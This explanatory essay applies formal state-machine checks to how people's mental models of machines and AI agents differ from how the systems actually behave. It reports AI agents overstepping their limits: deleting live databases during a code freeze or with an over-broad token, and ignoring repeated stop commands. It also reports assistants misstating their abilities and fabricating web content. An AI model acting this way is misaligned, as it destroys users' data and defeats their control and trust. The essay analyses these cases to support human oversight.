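The calculation is straightforward for a single history. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) uses the example of a car that can be on a dry road, on ice or off the road. From a dry stretch, the car moves to ice with probability 90% and slides off the road with probability 10%. From ice, it reaches a dry stretch with probability 50%, stays on ice with probability 25% and slides off with probability 25%. Once off the road, it stays there. The sensor shows "dry" or "icy", and it also shows "icy" when the car is off the road.

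After the readings *dry, icy*, the car is off the road with probability 10%. After *dry, icy, icy*, there are three possibilities:

| Actual sequence | Probability |
|---|---|
| Dry, ice, ice | 9/40 |
| Dry, ice, off the road | 9/40 |
| Dry, off the road, off the road | 4/40 |

The car has left the road in two of them, so the probability is 13/22, or 59%. The same word on the display goes with very different risks, depending on what came before it.

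Van der Maas and Junges want an alarm that sounds exactly when the risk exceeds a threshold. They write the alarm as a small state machine that reads the sensor's output, so it plays much the same role as a user model. With a threshold of 25% and histories of up to three readings, the correct alarm sounds after two "icy" readings in a row. To check a proposed alarm, a program has to look for a history that the alarm misjudges. Confirming that a given history is misjudged is quick, but showing that no such history exists belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is fast in every case. Even a close estimate of the highest risk is hard to compute.

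Hard problems are often manageable in practice. Van der Maas and Junges used L\*, the algorithm that Combéfis and colleagues used to learn user models, to produce alarms that were provably correct on 10²² histories, for systems with thousands of states. Some of these alarms had more than 100 states. The software behind a warning light can handle that many, but nobody could learn such rules from a manual.

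Probabilities in real systems may be unknown or known only as ranges, which complicates the calculation. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) found in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* that if some of the machine's choices have no known probabilities, tracking its possible states can take exponentially growing memory, though they also give a practical alternative. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) covers probabilities known only as ranges, such as a camera that is dirty between 2% and 20% of the time. It uses the highest risk that any values in the ranges would allow, which is still quick to check for a single history.

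### Where no program can give the answer

All these results assume a limit on the length of the history. Without one, the question is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly for every model. In *Approximate Diagnosis and Opacity of Stochastic Systems*, Lefaucheux sets out the result for Markov chains with hidden state, where no program can always decide whether some history would push the probability of a hidden fault above a fixed threshold, whatever threshold is chosen strictly between 0 and 1. This carries over to the history version of the criterion because, if the user has one extra command whose result depends on whether the fault is present, predicting that result within the tolerance is the same problem.

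The best-known result of this kind concerns probabilistic automata. In the terms used here, these are machines whose user gives commands and perceives nothing in return. The question is whether there is any sequence of commands *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₘ for which

π *M*(*a*₁) *M*(*a*₂) … *M*(*a*ₘ) *f* > λ

Here π lists the probabilities of the starting states, *M*(*a*) is the table of transition probabilities for command *a*, and *f* marks a chosen group of states. The left-hand side is the probability that the machine ends in this group, and λ is the threshold. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, credits the first proof to Nasu and Honda in 1969 and shows that seven states are enough, one fewer than the gearbox has. The transition probabilities can even stay fixed while only the starting probabilities vary from case to case.

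Even a seven-state machine can be this hard to check because the user is unsure which state it is in. The probabilities of the states can gain more digits after each command, and Rote's proof uses these digits to store words of any length. A threshold test can then detect whether two long words are identical, which is enough to encode a puzzle that no program can always solve. Speed and altitude caused the same difficulty in hybrid models.

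The table shows which versions of the check the result affects.

| Where the user's predictions have to be good enough | What is known |
|---|---|
| On average, with known frequencies for the commands | Quick to compute |
| In every hidden state | Quick to compute |
| After one given history | Quick to compute |
| After every history up to a fixed length | Hard in general, often feasible |
| After every history of any length, with δ = 0 | Quick, by comparing two copies of the machine |
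| After every history of any length, with δ between 0 and 1 | Undecidable |

An analyst may still be able to settle the last case for a particular machine. But no general tool can return the right verdict for every model, the way the original check does for finite deterministic machines.

Changing the question slightly can make it tractable again. Lefaucheux reports a fast method for deciding whether an observer who waits long enough will become as sure as they like that a fault has occurred. As with Oishi and colleagues' eventual observability, that certainty may come too late for a driver who has to brake now.

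Designers can also change the machine. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies random systems that are certain to reveal their complete state repeatedly, for instance by resetting with a visible signal. For some goals that a user must achieve with probability 1, this makes an otherwise undecidable problem solvable, because uncertainty cannot build up forever. The result does not cover a tolerance such as 1%, but a machine that always reveals its complete state at least once every 20 steps can be checked against one. The analyst needs to check only the histories of up to 20 steps that follow each revealed state. For the driving aid, a reliable camera test at regular intervals, with the result shown on the dashboard, would be enough.

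## Can a checkable model be made of a system that was trained?

The previous section assumed the driving aid's failure rates. For a real one, someone has to decide what the states are and then measure those rates. An autopilot's specification defines its states, but a neural network has no such specification. Its developers can inspect every number inside it, often billions of them, without finding a list of modes or the events that lead from one to another. The analyst has to build the machine model from outside, by querying the system or recording it at work, or else leave the network out and model only the software around it.

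### Learning a state machine by asking questions

Active automata learning builds a state machine from experiments on a system. Its best-known algorithm is L\*, which Combéfis and colleagues used to generate user models from a complete description of a machine. Without such a description, the algorithm has to get the answers to its queries by testing the machine itself.

Fortz, Ghassemi and colleagues (2026), in *A research agenda for active automata learning*, explain the two kinds of query a learning program uses. In a membership query, the program feeds the machine a sequence of events and records the response. In an equivalence query, it submits a candidate model and receives a counterexample if the model and the machine differ on any possible sequence.

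The program keeps the answers to its membership queries in a table, with a row for each sequence tried so far and a column for each continuation. Sequences with identical rows count as one state. Suppose a tester has the semi-automatic gearbox on a bench and can make it shift. If the only continuation is an upward push, the push takes the gearbox to Medium both at the start and after one up-shift, and to High after two up-shifts. The first two rows match, but adding one more up-shift to each sequence leads to rows that differ. The program therefore adds a column, "shift up, then push", which separates low-1 from low-2.

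Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a black box, a system the tester cannot look inside. However many sequences the tester tries, the machine might behave differently on a longer one. A finite set of tests is enough only if the tester knows a limit on the number of states, and even then the set can be huge. If the machine accepts ten inputs and could have six more states than the candidate, the tests may have to include all one million sequences of six inputs. According to *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025), answering equivalence queries is almost always infeasible in practice, and random tests can replace them.

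### What random tests can promise

Suppose the candidate agrees with the machine on *n* sequences drawn independently at random. If the two really disagreed on a share *p* of such sequences, the chance of missing every disagreement would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the share is below about 3/*n*. Computer scientists call such a model "probably approximately correct". "Probably" allows for the 5% risk that the share is higher and the tests missed the errors by chance, and "approximately" allows for the sequences on which the model is still wrong.

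The same arithmetic applies to any count of failures. If a driving aid brakes correctly in all of 300 independent trials, its failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A bound of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without such an error. If one failure occurs in *n* trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so a bound of one in 10,000 then takes about 47,000 trials.

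These bounds apply to an average over whatever the tester sampled. If predictions have to be good enough after every history, each situation the user can tell apart needs its own trials. With 25 situations, the 5% risk has to cover all of them together, so each needs about 62,000 trials, or roughly 1.6 million in total. The tester can count dirty-camera trials separately only if they can tell when the camera is dirty.

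A learned model is therefore better at finding surprises than at ruling them out. If the two-model check reports an error state, the analyst can replay the counterexample on the real machine. If the machine does the same thing, the surprise is genuine. Otherwise, the learning program can use the mismatch as a new counterexample to correct its model. But if the check finds nothing, there may still be a surprise in a part of the machine that the tests never reached.

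### From phone protocols to language models

Learning programs need a short list of inputs, which real systems rarely have. Aarts, Heidarian and Vaandrager, in *A Theory of History Dependent Abstractions for Learning Interface Automata*, address this by placing a program called a mapper between the learning program and the machine. The learning program works with a few abstract inputs, such as "enter the temporary password", and the mapper turns each into a concrete one that fits what has happened so far. They report that this approach produced a model of part of SIP, a protocol for setting up internet phone calls, with 29 states and 3,741 transitions.

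A language model would need a mapper too, since nobody can list everything a user might type. Aarts and colleagues point out that if the mapper always picks the same concrete version of an input, the tests can miss a fault. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". The tests would miss this failure if the mapper used only the first wording.

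In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss and colleagues applied L\* to recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The networks they studied sorted sequences into two classes. They answered equivalence queries by comparing the candidate with a simplified, finite version of the network. But as *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) notes, both models are only hypotheses about the network, so their agreement does not prove that either one matches it. The same paper describes a variant by Mayr and Yovine with the "probably approximately correct" guarantee. Mayr and Yovine had to cap the number of states and the length of the queries, because L\* may never finish if no finite state machine matches the network.

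Those networks gave the same answer every time, but a language model that draws its words at random does not, so a membership query no longer has a single answer. Fortz and colleagues list 35 open challenges for automata learning, and say it is not yet clear how expressive a model can be and still be learnable. Several recent studies of AI agents use a simpler method and count what the agents do.

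### Counting what agents do

A language model supplies a probability for each possible next word, and *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies probabilistic model checking directly to such outputs. Each state is the whole text so far, so the number of states multiplies with every word. An analyst checking an agent that works for hours needs much coarser states.

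Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built state machines from twelve public collections of traces, which are step-by-step logs of what agents did. They reduced each step to a label, such as "search", "edit" or "execute", and made one state for each label, so the current state is the label of the last step. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often one label followed another. The machines have only 7 to 43 states, yet on average they could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in runs not used to build them.

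Whether a run fitted the machine predicted failure no better than chance. Finer details, such as how often the agent visited each state and how improbable its moves were, predicted it much better. Risk scores based on these details were higher for a failing run than for a successful one about 80% of the time on one set of coding tasks, and 94% of the time on the dataset where they did best.

Cho and colleagues also calculate how many runs the method needs. If each of the 51 transitions in their coding-agent model appears in at least 1% of runs, then ln(51/0.05)/0.01, or about 693 runs, will reveal all of them with 95% confidence. This is the 3/*p* rule adjusted for 51 transitions instead of one. The guarantee does not cover rarer transitions. The method also deletes most transitions that occur only once in the collection, treating them as digressions. That is sensible for predicting a typical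 next step, but an analyst using the two-model check would want to keep these transitions, because the check is meant to find moves that users do not expect.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses states that look more like specification classes. For a simulated household robot, the states record whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. In one example, 31 of the 184 recorded moves from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, a probability of about 17%. A model checker uses these probabilities to compute the chance of staying safe from each state, and a monitor intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold. Warning the robot's language model cut the share of unsafe runs from 41% to 14%, but completed tasks fell from 59% to 48%. Stopping the robot at the same threshold cut unsafe runs to 3%,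 but completed tasks fell to 10%.

The monitor was useful, but the model behind it gives little information about how reliable the robot is. Wang and colleagues recorded only 30 runs per task, and even 30 runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. They calculate that certifying the household models to within 10 percentage points would take between 530 and 100,000 runs. The driving aid in the previous section had a tolerance of only 1%.

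Someone also has to choose the labels. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model for this. The language model condensed the logs of a penetration-testing agent (one that looks for ways to break into a computer), and a second program then learned a Markov chain from the condensed logs. The chain showed, among other things, that the agent repeatedly produced malformed commands. Using a language model saves labour, but any step it mislabels becomes a false transition in the chain, so the chain's accuracy depends on a second trained system.

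### Behaviour that depends on what happened long ago

A Markov chain predicts the next state from the present one alone, but an agent's next step may depend on an instruction from hours earlier, such as "don't delete anything". History matters even over short stretches. Across five of Cho and colleagues' datasets, knowing only the last label left an average of 0.93 bits of uncertainty about the next one, and a predictor that used more of the history reduced this to 0.73. Wang and colleagues name the Markov assumption as a primary threat to their results. Their guarantee covers errors from having too few runs, but not from a badly chosen set of states.

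*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes two tests of whether a Markov chain fits a system's recorded runs. The first compares an ordinary chain with one in which the next step also depends on the previous state, to see whether the second improves the fit enough to justify its extra probabilities. The second test uses the chain to predict how long runs take to succeed and compares the prediction with runs left out of the fitting. A mismatch can reveal behaviour that drifts as a run goes on. The chains passed the second test on all seven sets of traces from controlled simulations, but the paper leaves testing on raw logs from two widely used agent benchmarks to later work.

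Looking one state further back is unlikely to catch an instruction from hundreds of steps ago. An analyst who knows the instruction matters can add it to the state, but each added detail spreads the recorded runs over more states, leaving less data for each.

### Replacing a network with its error rates

A checkable model is easier to make when a neural network does one narrow job inside an otherwise conventional machine. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer.

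They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the right answers. The table gives its results for direction.

| Actual direction | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

In the machine model, these percentages replace both the camera and the network. When the aircraft is pointing straight, the controller receives the estimate "left" with probability 30.4% and steers accordingly. A probabilistic model checker can compute the chance that the aircraft will leave the taxiway or turn too far. The size of the network does not matter, because the model contains only the table.

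The zero in the table reflects that TaxiNet mistook left for right in none of 2,101 images. This shows only that the true error rate is probably below 0.14%, but the model gives the error a probability of zero. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the final result, but they ignored transitions that never appeared in the data and could not compute the intervals for more than four steps of taxiing within a two-hour limit.

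They also assumed that the images in service would resemble the test images. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much this assumption matters. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones, and found that the network estimated direction correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. For an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and pointing straight, they calculated that the worst-case chance of straying too far from the line over 40 steps was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark.

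Pooling all the images, as the earlier study did, gave 30.7%, which is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. The pooled model also draws the lighting afresh at every step, so a scene can change from bright to dark between one photograph and the next. Separate models are also more useful for writing a manual, since a pilot can see that it is dark and could follow a rule about when to take over.

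Watson and colleagues also give a rule for conditions that change unpredictably. The analyst finds a requirement on the aircraft's position that still holds at the end of each period if it held at the start, whatever the lighting. If the chance of an error in any one period is then at most ε, the chance over *k* periods, in any order of light and dark, is at most

1 − (1 − ε)*ᵏ*

With ε at 1%, the limit is about 40% over 50 periods. The rule covers any mixture of the conditions in the data, but it does not apply to snow if nobody photographed the taxiway in snow.

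### When the network changes

Each of these models describes one version of one network. Engineers who retrain TaxiNet must measure its errors again, though they can keep the rest of the model. When a provider replaces a language model, the 30,000 trials that supported a one-in-10,000 bound do not establish any bound for the new version.

A trained system may still have some of the structure that a checkable model needs. Cho and colleagues compared four language models on the same customer-service tasks. A single state machine built from all four could follow each of them perfectly, which is not very surprising because it was built from their runs. Stronger evidence comes from the machines built from each language model separately, which had nearly the same states and shared a core that made up 80% to 92% of the transitions. This similarity is plausible because an agent's tools determine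 much of what it can do next.

The warning signs of failure carried over less well between language models. On average, a predictor trained and tested on runs from the same language model ranked a failing run above a successful one 88% of the time. When the training runs came from a different language model, this fell to 79%. After an update, an analyst could perhaps keep the list of states but would have to measure the rates again. The evidence is limited to four language models on one family of tasks, and an update that gives the agent a new tool would change the states too.

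Repeating 30,000 trials after every update is feasible if the tasks are short and a computer can run and grade them. It is much harder if each trial is a drive on a real road, or if a person has to judge the result.

### Checking the software around the model

An AI agent acts through ordinary software. The language model produces a request to send an email or delete a file, and other code carries it out, blocks it or prompts the user to decide. Programmers designed that code, so an analyst can describe it as a state machine.

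*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, mentions formal models that include the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle", a component that may produce any allowed request at any time. The model checker tries them all, so nobody has to estimate how likely each request is. The result still holds if the language model is replaced, as long as the surrounding software stays the same.

*Faramesh* (2026) describes a small machine of this kind with five states. A request begins as "proposed" and moves to "evaluating", where the software compares it with the current policy. It then becomes "permitted", "denied" or "deferred". A deferred request waits for something such as a person's approval, and goes back to "evaluating" when the approval arrives.

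The two-model check works on this machine unchanged. Users would naturally assume that a request they approve will go ahead. But if an administrator tightens the policy while the request is waiting, the second evaluation can end in denial. The machine is then in "denied" and the user model in "permitted", which is an error state. The designer could explain the second evaluation in the manual, but would also need to show its result, since users can't otherwise know it.

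Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous. For example, an invented assistant has a button labelled "Allow". The user believes that pressing it approves one email, but the software records permission to send emails for the rest of the session. The specification classes are "asks before sending" and "sends without asking". The search finds an error state after the assistant asks to send an email and the user presses the button. The analyst can find this fault without knowing anything about the neural network, and a clearer label would fix it.

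Researchers have started to specify and check real designs in this way. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) models the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI systems to tools, as a transition system whose states include the permissions granted so far. *Anumati* (2026) uses seven states to model consent between an agent and a second agent whose services it uses. A model checker confirmed nine properties, including that if the second agent's capabilities change, the first cannot use them until it has consented again. The search allowed only three policy changes and two capability changes, so it does not prove the properties for histories with more changes.

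A similar rule for updates could reset every permission to "ask first" whenever the provider replaces the assistant's language model. Users would find this tiresome if updates were frequent, but they would no longer rely on permissions they gave to a different system.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems for agents, recommends concentrating verification on the code that enforces the permissions. This code is a relatively small part of any agent, and if it works, it limits the damage the untrusted parts can do. The argument holds only if every action passes through that code. An agent with permission to run any command may be able to send an email without using the email tool. If the model leaves out this route, it will pass a check that the real system should fail.

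The check also establishes only what the agent cannot do. A user may know for certain that no email will be sent without approval, but still has to read each draft before approving it to find out what it says and whether it is addressed to the right person.

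## Do people have an adequate model of AI assistants and agents?

Pilots learn how an autopilot works from a manual, a training course and labelled displays, whereas people new to an AI assistant usually start with an empty text box. They piece together their user model from mode labels, permission prompts, product documentation, the system card (the developer's report on how it tested the AI model) and whatever the assistant writes about itself.

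An analyst can turn this material into a state machine only where it specifies which events can follow which. Documentation sometimes does this as definitely as an autopilot manual. For example, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) mentions that GitHub's coding agent can push its changes to a separate branch of a project but not directly to the main one.

| Where the user looks | Typical content | Can an analyst write it as a user model? |
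|---|---|---|
| Mode label | "Read-only" | Yes, once someone defines what counts as a change |
| Permission prompt | "Allow this command?" | Yes, if it is clear what an approval covers and how long it lasts |
| Documentation | Which branches the agent can push to | Yes |
| System card | How often the model refused harmful requests in a test | Only as a rate, for the probabilistic version of the check |
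| The assistant's own account | "I can't see your location" | Yes, but it may be false |

The last row is a problem because assistants can be wrong about themselves. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange in which Snapchat's assistant denied having access to a user's location and then named the nearest McDonald's. Language models also misjudge their own skill. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it, and every model tested was overconfident. Asking the assistant is the easiest way to learn about it, but an analyst should check its answers before adding them to a user model.

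### Expecting the machine to choose like a person

Most people guess what an assistant can do from what they have seen it get right, rather than from reading its system card. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured these guesses. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task and trained a program to predict the revisions. They then scored eight language models on how well their answers matched the expectations the program predicted.

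GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, when confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones counted equally. It scored lowest, at 0.379, for a cautious user who would rely on the model only when at least 99% sure. This reversal is weak evidence, because the best model on the second measure scored just 0.392 and each score rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The reasoning for why a more capable model can do worse is sounder. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem will reasonably trust it with easier ones. If that user asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong, whereas a user who asks the weaker model only arithmetic questions will get no wrong answers.

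The language models in that study are long out of date, and their particular gaps may have closed. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) looked at choices that have no correct answer, where making a model more capable does not remove the problem. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine decisions for real money, such as how much to bet on a 35% chance of tripling it and how much to give a stranger. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus for coming within 10%.

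In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also expected the chatbot to share their own tastes. He and colleagues describe a person's expectation as

ρ*a* + (1 − ρ)*ā* + *rb*

Here *a* is the person's own choice, *ā* is the average human choice, and *b* is how far the AI's choice is from that average. The AI chooses *ā* + *b*, so a person who predicts its choice accurately has ρ = 0 and *r* = 1. A higher ρ means the person projects more of their own taste onto the AI, and a lower *r* means they overlook more of its bias.

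Improving an AI can therefore make its users worse off. Suppose *r* is one half, and a user who decides without studying the problem is typically off by 1 unit. An AI that is off by 2.1 units seems to the user to be off by 1.05, so the user never delegates to it. After an update, the AI is off by 1.9 units but seems to be off by only 0.95. The user now delegates any decision that would take too much effort to study, and gets a worse result than by deciding without studying it.

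The size of *r* may not carry over to other systems, because GPT-4o had to answer without working through the problem and participants did not know which model they were predicting. The tendency to project one's own tastes probably will carry over. People with different tastes predicted different choices from the same machine, so they could not all have been right, whatever it chose. Participants who had used AI more did not predict its choices any better. In a follow-up, 300 new participants predicted other people's choices instead. They projected their own tastes about as strongly but were substantially more accurate, so projection works tolerably well for predicting people but badly for predicting AI.

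Visible reasoning may encourage the same habit. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that people who think of an AI in human terms infer broad competence from success at a narrow task, because the two often go together in people. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that participants used an AI less after seeing it make more errors. It also distinguishes the accuracy of users' expectations about the AI's abilities from their confidence in those expectations. Users can therefore become more cautious without getting better at predicting where the AI will make errors.

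### Commands that do not exist

Whether an assistant's software can open a web page has a yes-or-no answer, unlike how often the assistant is right, so an analyst can compare users' expectations with the machine exactly. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, using logs of a free chat service from 2023 and 2024. The service's public code shows that the assistant could not browse the web, run programs or remember earlier conversations.

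They screened 11,429 conversations about programming with language models, then read the likely cases themselves. In 450 of them, about 4%, the user wrote as if the assistant had at least one ability it lacked. The most common was web access, in 221 conversations, and another 84 contained a request to run a program. Some of these users may only have been testing the assistant, and the screening may have missed other cases, so 4% is a rough figure.

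Users who believe an assistant can open web pages when it cannot are in an augmenting state, like drivers whose gearbox manual describes a non-existent fourth level. The gearbox would do nothing if a driver tried to select that level, but the assistant often replied as if the command had worked. After one user asked it to look at a web page, it listed "some key points from the linked website". Only about a quarter of the web-access conversations contained an explicit statement that the assistant could not do something. The user may therefore end up in an error state, believing that the answer came from the page when the assistant had made it up.

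In another conversation, the assistant wrote a program for a weather dataset it had never seen and invented some of the column names. When the program failed, the assistant suggested that the user check whether the data had loaded correctly.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that these assistants should use something outside the conversation to show what they can do. One option would be a light that comes on only when the software fetches a page, because the language model could not turn it on by writing that it had read the page. Many assistants can now browse the web, but two that look alike may have different tools.

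### When a better explanation does not help

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explaining the system more fully would solve these problems, using 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use a writing assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant generates suggestions. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a job application letter. The assistant offered five suggestions at a time, and the researchers had made it put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of them.

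The people who saw the longer video better understood how the assistant worked, but their letters contained about two-thirds of a standard deviation more mistakes. They also accepted more faulty suggestions per word. The letters did not differ in relevance, flow or tone. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have led people to trust it too much.

I would not put much weight on the size of this effect.

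In an eight-person pilot, the difference had run in the opposite direction, with faulty suggestions making up 22% of accepted suggestions after the short video and 11% after the long one. In the 48-person study, two-thirds of the short-video group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the long-video group. That difference alone could affect the number of mistakes. The researchers found no sign that native language explained who accepted faulty suggestions, but the sample was too small to rule this out.

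Still, the result makes sense in terms of specification classes. The two classes the writers had to tell apart were suggestions with a mistake and suggestions without one. The longer video explained that a language model produces candidates and a filter trims them, which doesn't help writers do that. A one-sentence warning that two in five suggestions contained a mistake would have been more useful.

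### Permission prompts and named modes

An agent that edits files or runs commands often has to get the user's permission first. Between June and August 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use such agents, then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents do, but 63% doubted whether agents do what they claim. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent.

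Of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the true rates of inattention are probably higher. People can't be relied on to review the result afterwards either. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), some people who built a website with a coding agent felt no need to review its changes because they could preview the site.

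Careful reading doesn't help if the meaning of an answer is unclear. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. Suppose a user refuses a command that deletes a folder. The user believes the folder is safe, but the software has blocked only that command, and the agent can still put the same deletion in a script. If the user has already approved scripts, the two-model check finds an error state as soon as the user presses "Reject".

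Named modes are meant to spare users some of these decisions. In a typical "plan" mode, a coding agent may read files and propose changes but has to wait for approval before making any. As a user model this has two states, planning and acting, joined by the user's approval. The label leaves several rules open:

- Running a project's tests may look like reading, but tests can write files or alter a database.
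- An approval may cover only the plan on the screen, or also any changes the agent makes to it along the way.
- Helper agents that the first agent starts may or may not inherit its mode.

How the software enforces the mode matters even more. One product might remove the agent's editing tools during planning, while another might leave them available and instruct the agent not to use them. Both can display the word "plan" and behave identically for weeks. Removing the tools prevents edits unless the agent finds another route, but the instruction only makes edits unlikely, so a manual for the second product that rules out edits is wrong.

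Of the practitioners surveyed, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Read-only access prevents data from being changed, but not from being seen or passed on. Wang and colleagues describe an agent at a financial firm that exported 45,000 customer records after a request worded as routine administration. An agent can export records without changing them. For a user who cares whether the data stays inside the company, read-only and full access may belong to the same specification class.

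### Three incidents

Wang and colleagues sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. In 453 incidents, a person took part at each step, and in the other 242 the agent worked by itself between points of human involvement. All 12 kinds occurred in both groups. The counts reflect what journalists and others chose to report, so they do not show how common each kind of failure is.

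The largest kind, with 261 incidents, is "boundary violation", in which an agent accesses or does more than the user thought they had delegated. The two-model check suits only some of these, and is better suited to those that depend on what the agent had the power to do. It would not have helped, for example, when a student asked an image tool to make her photograph look more professional and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes, because nobody would have thought to include a state for that in a user model.

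In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The company's founder had imposed the freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. If the specification classes are "the agent can change the database" and "the agent cannot", the founder's expectation moved to the second class when he typed the freeze instruction, while the software stayed in the first. This mismatch was an error state, and it existed before the agent deleted anything.

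A check based on the manual might still have passed, because nothing in Wang and colleagues' account shows that Replit had promised that a typed freeze would hold. The faulty rule may have existed only in the founder's mental model, like the folk model that Rushby guessed for pilots. An analyst should include this rule because it is easy to believe about an agent that follows most typed instructions.

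If the user model includes that belief, a check of the surrounding software would catch the fault. In the counterexample, the user types the freeze, then the agent requests a deletion and the software carries it out. Wang and colleagues make the same point about typed bans, which an agent weighs against its other instructions. A freeze switch that withdrew the agent's access to the database would remove the error state.

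The second case is harder to catch. A Cursor coding agent working on a routine task for PocketOS used an access token, which works like a password for programs. Someone had issued the token for managing domain names, but it also allowed the agent to delete the live system. The agent deleted the database and all its backups in about nine seconds. Again the error state came before the deletion, starting as soon as the agent could use the token. But an analyst who modelled the token by its stated purpose would have left out the deletion, so the search would have missed the error state. To catch it, the machine model would have had to include the hosting company's actual rules.

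A blocking state is easier to see in the third case. A director of alignment at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent delete emails from her inbox and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the program. Her user model had no transition for another deletion after a stop command, yet she could see the deletions happening. If her commands reached the agent only as more text for the language model to read, a check of the software would have found the fault. If the commands were lost before they reached the agent, the check would have found the fault only if the analyst had allowed for lost messages.

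Wang and colleagues found that public reports rarely document approval requirements or background activity consistently, and an analyst needs these details to build a machine model. The three classifications are therefore plausible reconstructions that the companies' own records could change.

### Could the check test for meaningful human control?

Some ethicists and engineers hold that people should keep "meaningful human control" over AI systems. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons, and the term still has no universally accepted definition. An influential version by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven requires that the system respond to the relevant human moral reasons, and that at least one person who designs or uses it have a proper moral and technical understanding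 of what it can do.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns these conditions into four properties for designers. One is that people and AI systems have "appropriate and mutually compatible representations" of the task, their roles, their surroundings and each other's abilities and limits. The paper's example of a failure is a car whose driver believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control.

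That example is an error state, and the two-model check could search for every sequence of events that leads to it. The check could therefore give "compatible" an exact meaning for questions such as who is steering or whether an agent can send an email. It also allows the two representations to differ in detail.

The check also bears on responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that people should not have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability to control the system. If even a user with a perfect memory could not have predicted what a command would do, it is hard to blame an ordinary user for giving it. A counterexample from the check would be good evidence in a dispute over blame.

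A pass is much less informative, because the theory requires an actual person to understand the system, while the check tests only what the interface and manual make available. It also doesn't cover whether the user has time to act. Correctly displaying what the token could do might have stopped someone at PocketOS from leaving the token within the agent's reach, but it wouldn't have helped during the nine seconds the deletion took. A company that wanted a certificate could also choose specification classes so broad that almost any design would pass.

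Machines also need suitable models of their users. An automated car, for example, needs to represent how quickly a distracted driver can take over. But the check treats the machine model as correct and looks for faults on the user's side. An analyst could include the car's estimate of the driver's attention in the machine's state, but would then need a third model, of the driver's real attention, to compare it with.

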